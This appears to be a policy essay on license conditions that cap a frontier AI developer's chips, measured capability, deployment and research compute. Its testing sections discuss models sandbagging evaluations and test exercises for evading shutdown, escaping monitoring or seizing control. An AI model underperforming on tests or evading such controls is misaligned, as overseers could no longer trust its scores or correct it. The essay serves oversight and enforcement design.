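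The treaty's register is a useful model for the details. It would list the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network links of the chips in each cluster, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop an owner from writing off chips that still run.

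The 90-day interval is too long for a cap, though. A licensee could rent 100,000 chips, train to 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and return them between updates. The limit should apply every day, and the register should record the highest daily total.

### Chips the licensee owns, rents or controls

A cap on chips the licensee "owns" would miss most frontier developers, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most of them do not own the chips they use. They rent much of their computing capacity from companies like Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The executive order's term, "possess", would be little better, because a court could reasonably find that the cloud company possesses a rented chip and the customer only uses it.

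The license should count a chip if the licensee or an affiliate owns it, rents it, or can decide what runs on it. It should also count chips that a contractor uses to train a model for the licensee. To define affiliates, the license could use the language in S. 4214, which covers any entity that controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

Licensees that rent out chips as cloud providers need an exception. Chips leased to unrelated customers shouldn't count toward the cap while the lease prevents the licensee from using them. A lease that the licensee can cancel overnight should not qualify, since the licensee could take back the chips whenever it wanted to train a model.

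Counting every rented chip equally penalizes short rentals. A licensee that needs 20,000 extra chips for three days to handle a surge in customers would breach a daily limit. The regulator could instead cap chip-hours, at about 70 million for the equivalent of 8,000 chips running for a year. But multiplying chip-hours by a chip's peak speed gives operations at peak speed, so this would be a compute cap that includes inference, and the regulator could no longer detect a breach by counting machines. Allowing small surges, with notice to the regulator, would keep the simpler daily limit.

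### The company as the unit

Counting all of a company's chips fits with the argument that AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes this approach. Its sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

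Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that models are hard to define and will be harder still to define if they keep learning while in use, whereas companies change more slowly and are easier for generalist officials to track. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

If a company spreads its compute across many small models, a cap on its total chip holdings limits it better than a cap per model, because all the models have to share the same chips. A cap on holdings also works without a definition of a model.

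Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to divide their spending among separate companies to stay under the threshold. They say courts and regulators already have tools to deal with this, such as piercing the corporate veil (holding owners responsible for a company they use as a front) and the common-control tests of banking law. They add that an attempt would be conspicuous because there are so few frontier developers. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller companies that the law doesn't cover, but this risk matters much less for a sanction on one named licensee.

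Their argument supports regulating the company as a whole but gives little support for capping its chips. They mainly discuss whom the law should cover and leave open what it should require. Several of the dangers they use to justify regulating companies, including stolen algorithmic secrets and sabotage by staff, would remain even if the licensee had half as many chips.

### The costs of a holdings cap

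Suppose a licensee controls 400,000 H100-equivalents and uses 250,000 of them to serve customers. The regulator then caps its total at 300,000. If the licensee keeps serving all its customers, it still has 50,000 chips for training, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. To leave only 8,000 spare, the cap would have to be 258,000. A 10% fall in customer demand would then free another 25,000 chips, and with 33,000 spare the licensee could reach 10^26 FLOP in 88 days. The licensee could also free chips by dropping its least profitable customers, which might include hospitals that the regulator wanted to protect.

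A cap on total chips cannot restrain training tightly and still leave room for service unless the license also divides compute between customers and research. It can, however, stop growth. A freeze at 400,000 chips, similar in form to the Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's assets, would let existing customers keep their service while a separate compute cap limited each model. As better software serves more users per chip, even a frozen total will leave more room for training.

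Safety research also suffers, because the licensee that skipped a test needs chips to run it. Since the same chips can also train models, the license could exempt from the count any chips that an outside auditor controls and uses to test the licensee's models, rather than trust the licensee's own labels.

Some companies use many of their chips for work unrelated to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the difficulty of separating frontier AI at Google and Meta from their core business, such as the systems that recommend advertisements. A company-wide freeze would limit those systems too. Excluding them would require the regulator to check what each chip is doing, which would remove the advantage of simply counting chips.

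A license should specify from the first day how the cap treats chips on order. The Commerce proposal would have required companies to report clusters they planned to acquire within six months, which would give a regulator useful warning. If the cap exempted all existing orders, a company that expected a sanction would place large orders beforehand. If it counted them at once, a licensee could be in breach because of contracts it had signed lawfully and couldn't cancel. A fair compromise is to require notice of every order but count a chip only when the licensee can use it. Deliveries above the cap would stay in sealed storage until the licensee sold them or leased them to an unrelated company.

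Under a cap of 100,000 "chips", a licensee could more than double its computing speed by replacing H100s with newer chips. By Rahman's figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack system is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Stating the cap in H100-equivalents prevents this, provided the license gives the H100's speed as a fixed number and not as whatever Nvidia currently publishes. The licensee could still replace old chips with fewer, faster ones to save power. It should report each replacement before switching on the new chips, and the old ones should count toward the cap until it has sold or destroyed them.

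## Capping measured capability

A regulator that caps FLOP or chips has to guess what the licensee can build with them. Capping the model's score in a capability evaluation avoids that guess, and the cap doesn't loosen as training methods improve. The same evaluation applies to distilled, merged and downloaded models, so the regulator doesn't need a rule for counting a teacher model's compute.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advised California's working group on frontier AI that capability tracks risk more closely than compute does and adapts better to new techniques, but is harder to define and measure. That difficulty matters more under a cap, because a test score may decide whether a company has broken the law.

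### What the cap could measure

The simplest cap names one benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. But benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, lasted about six months. It appeared in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it that July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one of two test setups, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

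If the licensee's current model already scores 98% on a test, its next model can score at most two points higher, however much better it is. A cap therefore needs a test on which the current model scores well below the maximum. The table lists recent scores from ARC Prize, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the programmer Simon Willison and Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

| Test | Subject | Recent scores | Room left |
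|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | GPT-6.2 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 93.8% | Little |
| ARC-AGI-3 (listed scores) | Puzzle games | GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 97.7% | Almost none |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | GPT-6 Astra 98% | Almost none |
| ExploitBench | Computer security | GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% | None |
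| ExploitGym | Computer security | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% | Plenty |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% | Some |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Preparing tax work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 10.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6%, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% | Plenty |

Room alone doesn't make a test suitable. The tax test still separates frontier models, but no regulator wants to forbid good tax work.

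The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score, and estimates all the values together. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index can outlast any single benchmark because Epoch AI can add harder ones.

In September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. It also found that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, so an error of 3 points in either direction amounts to two or three months of progress.

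Adding data can also change older models' scores. In June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI listed Fable 5 at 161. A cap of 162 would have allowed the model in June and forbidden it in September, although nobody had changed it. To prevent this, the license would have to freeze the index, with its benchmarks, data and code, on a stated date. A frozen index will eventually saturate, so the regulator would need to adopt a new edition every year or so and say which one applies to models already tested.

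A cap based on a capability index would also have to specify whose index it uses. Anthropic has its own version with many internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to the profile *Epoch AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has one too.

*Task length.* METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. A legislator can grasp this more easily than an index value of 162, but METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of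 those. Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The result also depends on which curve is fitted to the test data. An error analysis by METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. From the same test results, one statistician could put a model at 16 hours, over a 12-hour cap, and another could put it at 10.4, under the cap. Until METR has more long tasks, its measure can't support a cap on a frontier developer.

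The cap could instead target a dangerous ability, for example by forbidding models that complete more than a stated share of hacking tasks such as those in ExploitGym. This comes closest to the regulator's concern, but it could also limit defensive uses, because the skills that let a model attack a network also help it find and repair flaws. In biology, the tester can't let a model help someone make a pathogen, and has to infer the danger from written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A biology score is therefore weaker evidence than a hacking score, which the tester can base on watching the model break into a practice system.

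### A score of 72% under a cap of 70%

Suppose the license caps a model at 70% on a test of 500 questions, drawn from a large pool of similar ones. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For p = 0.7 and n = 500, it is 4 percentage points. A model that scores 72% might deserve anything from 68% to 76%, so the result doesn't show whether it is over the limit.

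The license can deal with this in three ways. It can treat any measured score above 70% as a breach. It can add a guard band of 3.4 points, so that the regulator finds a breach only above 73.4%, where the regulator can be about 95% sure that the true score exceeds 70%. Or it can put the burden of proof on the licensee, which must then score no more than 66.6% to show that it is under the limit. The true score is what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The table gives the approximate chance that each rule produces a finding of breach.

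| Breach if the score is above | True score 69% | True score 72% | True score 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.6% | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 30% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 73.4% | 1.5% | 23% | 90% |

If the measured score is taken at face value, a compliant model with a true score of 69% fails almost a third of the time. The guard band nearly removes that risk, but with it a model with a true score of 72% passes more than three-quarters of the time.

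A license could sensibly set two thresholds. A score of up to 66.6% would clear the model, and a score above 73.4% would be a breach. For a score in between, the licensee would have to keep the model out of use while the tester ran 2,000 fresh questions, which would reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points.

Many good tests are much smaller than this. After its June 2026 revision, FrontierMath has 338 problems, which gives a margin of about 5 points at a score of 70%. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems and a margin of 14 points.

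A drafter can avoid most of this error by defining the limit as the average score on one fixed list of questions. The only remaining randomness is in the model's answers, which may differ from run to run. Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 questions, never solves 100, and solves each of the remaining 100 half the time. Its expected score is 70%, with a margin of error of 2 points for one run and 0.8 for the average of six. This makes the legal rule much cleaner, but it also ties the rule to 500 particular questions, so the rule fails once the licensee learns what they are.

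Repeated testing creates another loophole. A model with a true score of 72% has a 17% chance of scoring 70% or less on one test. If the licensee may take five tests with fresh questions and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to 61%. A regulator could likewise test a compliant model until it fails. The license should specify the number of official tests and require that all their results be pooled.

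These calculations don't allow for mistakes in the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June revision as addressing errors in 42% of the problems. A licensee facing a finding of breach would check every answer in the key. It should have the right to challenge those answers, probably through an independent expert so that the questions stay secret.

### How the test setup can decide the result

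In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% that month with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Whether the model complied with a cap of 80% would therefore depend on the test setup.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. OpenAI had investigated this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it raised the model's score on the public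 games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now reports both setups. It defends the standard one because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which is a good way to compare models. For a cap, OpenAI's argument is better, because the danger depends on what the model can do in the software people really use. But OpenAI made that argument when it wanted a high score, and a capped licensee, wanting a low one, would presumably argue for the minimal interface.

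Scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, while in the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. Scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests vary less, but still enough to matter. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI comparison in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on a graduate-level science test, depending on the configuration.

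Outsiders can also raise a model's score after the official test. The Strands Agents team, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness and scored 99.95%, compared with a listed score of 30.16%, without retraining the model. If the cap applied to the highest score anyone could ever get, a licensee could breach its license because an outsider wrote better software.

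A fairer rule would require testing each model in both a common setup and the best setup the licensee uses or sells, and would apply the cap to the higher score. If someone later finds a much stronger setup, the regulator could order a new test and restrict the model from then on, without treating its earlier use as a violation.

### What the protocol has to fix

The protocol belongs in a schedule to the license, so that both sides know it before the test. FrontierMath shows how much detail is possible, since Epoch AI publishes the exact prompt along with the limits on the model. A protocol for a cap should settle at least these points:

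- The version of the test, its answer key, its scoring code and the model. Epoch AI plans to tie each of its runs to an exact revision of the code, so that others can audit the result.
- The tools. FrontierMath lets the model run Python for up to 30 seconds at a time and lists eight extra software libraries by version number.
- The inference budget, or how much computation the model may use per task. FrontierMath ends an attempt at one million tokens and forces an answer after 660,000. A money limit can remove the very result that matters: ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000.
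- The number of attempts and how to combine them. METR runs each task six times. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, its average is 20%, but it will succeed at least once in six independent attempts 74% of the time. Counting any success makes sense for a task like breaking out of a sealed network, where one success is enough to do harm.
- Fine-tuning before the test. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail a hacking test that it could otherwise pass. The tester should be able to remove the refusals with a stated amount of extra training, because anyone who stole the weights could do so as well.
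- Who runs the test and who owns the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, which would rule out those questions for a cap on OpenAI.

Measuring a model's capability usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, even when the developer cooperates and no lawyers are involved. METR first tries different setups on a small practice set of tasks and then runs the main set. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of tokens.

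### Testing a model that does not exist yet

A developer can test a model only after training it, so by the time a score shows a breach, the forbidden model already exists and someone may steal it. This seems to be the most serious objection to relying on a capability cap alone.

Testing saved versions during training reduces the risk that a model passes the cap before anyone detects it. If a run lasts 90 days and a test takes two weeks, training advances by another 16% of the run before the result arrives. The license should therefore set a score below the cap at which training pauses, or require the licensee to pause during each test. Saved versions also lack the later training that makes a model useful, so the tester may need to apply a shortened form of that training to get a meaningful score.

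Developers can also forecast a large model's score from smaller ones trained by the same method. These forecasts are less reliable when ability jumps suddenly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. Epoch AI's published trend gives some sense of the uncertainty, although it extrapolates from past frontier models instead. For a new frontier model on 3 December 2026, it predicts an ECI of 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0, which covers more than eight months of progress. A developer with its own small models ought to do better, but a forecast this uncertain is useful only for setting how often to test, and a regulator shouldn't use one to find a breach.

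*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government measure capability with an index such as the ECI, ideally with some private benchmarks, and use the results to adjust how much compute companies must reserve for customers and for safety work. An error of 3 points would then make those shares somewhat too high or too low, but it would not put a lawful company in violation. The paper separately proposes a ceiling on the models that companies may use for AI research.

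### Scores that come out too low

Most precautions in AI testing exist because developers want high scores, but under a capability cap the licensee benefits from a low score. The licensee could deliberately lower the score. A model could also do this by itself, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on questions that the organizers keep wholly or partly private, to prevent models from training on the answers. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks. Keeping questions private also helps enforce a cap, because it is harder to underperform selectively on a test that one can't recognize. The questions have to stay secret while the model answers them, so the tester should run the model on computers that the licensee can't read. When METR tests open models,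 it already requires hosting companies to retain no data.

The tester also needs more access than a chat window provides, including the model's weights and the licensee's records. With the weights, it can fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the score rises by more than that little training should explain. With the records, it can compare the test results with the model's daily work. If the model writes much of the licensee's software but fails simple programming tasks under test, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

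A named executive should swear that the company has handed over every internal result on the capped ability, and that nobody trained or instructed the model to underperform. The executive can swear only to what a reasonable inquiry would reveal, so the oath won't expose a model that underperforms without the company's knowledge. But it makes hiding a high internal score a separate offence, which may be easier to prove than a breach of the cap. If a valid internal test gives a higher score than the official one, the license could include a presumption that the higher score is correct.

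### Abilities the test leaves out

GPT-6 Astra gets everything right on ExploitBench but passes fewer than one in twenty attempts at tax work. METR expects a single model's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. One number can't describe such uneven ability, and a cap on one test score leaves abilities outside that test uncapped.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and found recurring doubts about whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. *Measuring what matters* found that about half of the benchmarks it examined tested abstract notions such as "reasoning" without a clear and uncontested definition.

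A composite index such as the ECI covers more ground, but Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on it despite being very capable in their own field. A licensee could therefore stay under an ECI cap with a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at everything else. A ceiling on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability would catch this model, and a license could add similar ceilings for other dangerous capabilities.

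Each added ceiling also adds a chance of error. If a model is exactly at ten limits and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a breach, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. It seems best to set two or three ceilings on specific dangerous abilities, backed by a frozen composite index with a somewhat higher limit. The compute cap would remain as a backstop for whatever the tests miss.

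### Rewriting a ban on superintelligence

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar sets the most ambitious capability limit now before Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

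The sponsors want to stop anyone from building a system that could take control away from people. Their proposed agency would monitor models at every stage for dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of any it finds. Broad wording serves that purpose because nobody knows which ability would be decisive, and developers could design around a fixed list. But the bill's severe penalties depend on the definition, so readers need to agree on what it covers.

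A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of AGI based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that the model is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

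"Human" performance is also unclear. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. A model that scores 60% is therefore above or below human level depending on which figure one uses. The words "easily be modified" set no limit on the time, money or compute a modification may take. Testers cannot directly measure whether a model could disempower humanity, because they cannot let it try.

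A testable version might read as follows:

> The licensee may not use, release or continue training a model that, in a test under Schedule 1, (a) exceeds the professional score on at least 8 of the 10 sets of tasks in Schedule 2, or (b) completes more than 2 of the 20 exercises in Schedule 3, which test whether it can evade shutdown, escape monitoring or seize control of a simulated network. The tester must test the model as supplied and again after fine-tuning it with no more than 10^22 FLOP, and the higher result counts. A model exceeds a professional score only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is above the professional score.

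Schedule 2 would state each professional score as a number, which the regulator would set beforehand by giving the tasks to people with, say, five years of paid experience in the field, about the average for the experts METR hires. The fine-tuning limit replaces the phrase "easily be modified", and the exercises in a sealed environment substitute for overthrowing a government. The figures 8, 2 and 10^22 are judgements, and a regulator should try the clause on existing models before adopting these figures.

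The sponsors could fairly object that this version is too narrow, because a model might endanger people in a way that none of the 20 exercises covers. The license can keep their broader wording as a statement of purpose. Weil and colleagues recommend such statements to guide and limit later updates. The regulator could then add an exercise when a new danger appears and notify the licensee, but penalties would depend only on the schedules in force on the day of the test.

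## Capping deployment, internal use and research compute

A model that fails its capability test should stay out of use, but the license has to specify which uses it bars. Customers might use the model through an app while the licensee's engineers use it to write the next training program. Even if both stop, the licensee can keep training a successor. The regulator therefore needs separate limits on who outside the company may use a model, what the company may use it for, and how much compute the company may use for developing better models.

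### Limits on outside use

The crudest way to cap deployment is to limit the number of users. Under a cap of one million, a licensee with a single business customer complies, on one reading of "user", even if that customer's app serves fifty million people. Software agents make the count even less meaningful, since one subscriber can start hundreds of them. Tokens served per day are a better unit, because the licensee already counts them for billing.

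A limit on access channels might allow the chat app but ban access through the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. An inspector can check compliance by trying to buy API access. The ban should also cover cloud companies that resell the model.

The regulator could also switch off functions such as running code or browsing the web, which would be an appropriate restriction for the licensee whose model broke into another firm's servers. But any customer with API access can restore these functions by connecting the model to the customer's own tools, so this restriction is weak unless the regulator also shuts off API access.

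Barring a model from sectors such as banking and power grids protects the places where a failure would do the most harm. The licensee knows whom it bills but may not know that a consultancy is using the model on a bank's systems. A fair condition would require the licensee to include the ban in every contract and inquire into each large customer. The licensee would be in breach only if it skipped the inquiry or kept serving a customer it knew was breaking the ban. The regulator could instead list permitted sectors, which would let hospitals keep their service.

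A ban on releasing weights is the easiest of these limits to define. It is also the most urgent, because nobody can reverse a release. The ban should cover giving the weights to customers to run on their own computers.

### Article 93 and two Italian orders

The closest thing to a deployment cap in force for frontier models is *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. For a restriction or recall, the article's only stated test is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", which gives a provider little idea of what would trigger one.

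A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine, which the European Commission says can reach 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says formal powers are the next step if those fail. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under Article 93.

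The power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the European market, so an American developer could probably comply by closing its European service while its staff kept using the model at home. A request to reduce systemic risk might reach further. A drafter can learn more from the procedure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and that the Commission can then make the provider's commitments legally binding. A provider that has proposed a precise limit will struggle to argue later that it is unclear.

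National regulators have already restricted AI services under data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then listed the changes it required, including clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and age checks. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes. The list worked much like release criteria, and the prospect of regaining the Italian market gave OpenAI a reason to meet them.

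DeepSeek responded differently when the Garante issued a similar order in January 2025. The companies behind it had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it at first, and anyone could download R1's weights. A licensee that wants to keep its license is closer to OpenAI's position.

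### Why a deployment cap alone leaves scaling untouched

Neither Italian order limited the size of the next model. A deployment cap can help the licensee train that model by freeing chips. The licensee in the earlier example has 400,000 H100-equivalents, 250,000 of which serve customers. If the regulator halves outside use, 125,000 chips become available for training, and at 40% utilization they can perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. The licensee would lose revenue, but with patient investors it could bear the loss for a while.

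A company can also keep the model for itself. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that leading companies will have less and less reason to release their best models, because safeguards and product work take effort away from research and each release may provoke the government. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to estimate that between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic staff averaged about 5 points ahead of the public ones on the company's own capability index.

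Internal use matters because it speeds up research. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI's own share falls below half once one allows for this. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

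software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If the regulator cuts research compute to a quarter and labour stays the same, progress falls to 0.25^0.45, or 54% of its former rate. To get the same slowdown by restricting internal use of AI, the regulator would have to cut research labour to about a third. The exponents are rough, but on this model a license that limits only one input lets the licensee make up some of the loss by using more of the other.

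### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. The third would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

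The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal but admit that it is subjective and hard to do well. It would fail as a license condition because two competent assessors could disagree in good faith by a factor of ten.

The 25% rule cleverly avoids having auditors judge whether work counts as safety research. The company would have to publish all the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions, so its rivals would also get any capability improvements it made.

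The two minimums leave 5% of compute for everything else. For the licensee with 400,000 chips, that is 20,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 145 days if a single run uses them all. But chips sit idle during repairs and installation, and if 7% of the fleet is idle, the licensee cannot meet both minimums. The license should therefore set the minimums as shares of the compute in use and require a separate audit of idle chips.

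Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research doesn't necessarily slow scaling. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but it still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline, or from 25% to 14% under a milder assumption. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These estimates depend on assumed values for how quickly safety research produces results. If they are roughly right, a regulator who wants only more safety work could leave capability research alone, but one who wants to restrain the licensee's scaling has to limit capability research directly.

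Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year. However, a percentage cap allows more research compute as the licensee's fleet grows. If the fleet doubles, 15% of the new total equals 30% of the old one. A license should therefore also state the limit in H100-equivalent hours, or combine the percentage with a freeze on total holdings.

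### Which models the licensee may use for research

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a shorter wait than the nine-month rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

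Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Under Häggström's optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical level of ability, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

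Anthropic's wording would also make a poor license condition. The wait starts "after training", applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A licensee could dispute all three phrases. Training has no natural end, since developers keep adjusting a model after its main run, and a researcher's aim is hard to prove.

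annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers better language. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and may use that saved version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. Suppose the wait is 90 days. If the licensee files one version on 1 March and an improved one on 1 May, staff may use the first from 30 May and the second from 30 July. Nobody has to decide when training ended.

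This version of the rule also covers all internal work, so an auditor doesn't have to determine whether an engineer was using the model for payroll software or for the next training run. Continuing to train a model version's own weights doesn't count as use. Delaying training too, annawang argues, would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would add to the overhang of unused methods. An exception lets the auditor release one named version early in an emergency. The rule covers a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, and a license would have to define "substantially" as a number of points on a named test.

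An age limit becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up and the danger grows. At the pace Epoch AI measured, 14 index points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest. At twice that pace, it is 21 points behind. The limit on capability research compute has the advantage of working immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the compute limit but would ideally use both.

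Enforcing an age limit still requires tracking where compute goes. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors must be able to tell internal jobs from external ones and confirm that no restricted model is running on hidden chips. The licensee might also get around the limit by using a rival's newest model for research through the rival's API. The license should apply the same waiting period to rivals' models, counted from public release because the licensee can't know when a rival finished training.

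Patel would go further and let a company use a model to build its successor only after the model has been public for 90 days. The argument is that a model too risky for the public is even riskier when it builds other models. That is persuasive for an industry-wide law. But if a licensee has already skipped a safety test, the rule would give it another reason to rush an untested model to customers, and the regulator may have barred the release anyway.

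### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for measuring compute use. It starts with a database where the company logs every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and owner. For research jobs, the log also records the code and datasets. For jobs that answer requests, it records the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids storing it.

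The company then converts all chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job as capabilities work or not, using both AI and human reviewers. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. Dean and Larsen give illustrative shares for a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
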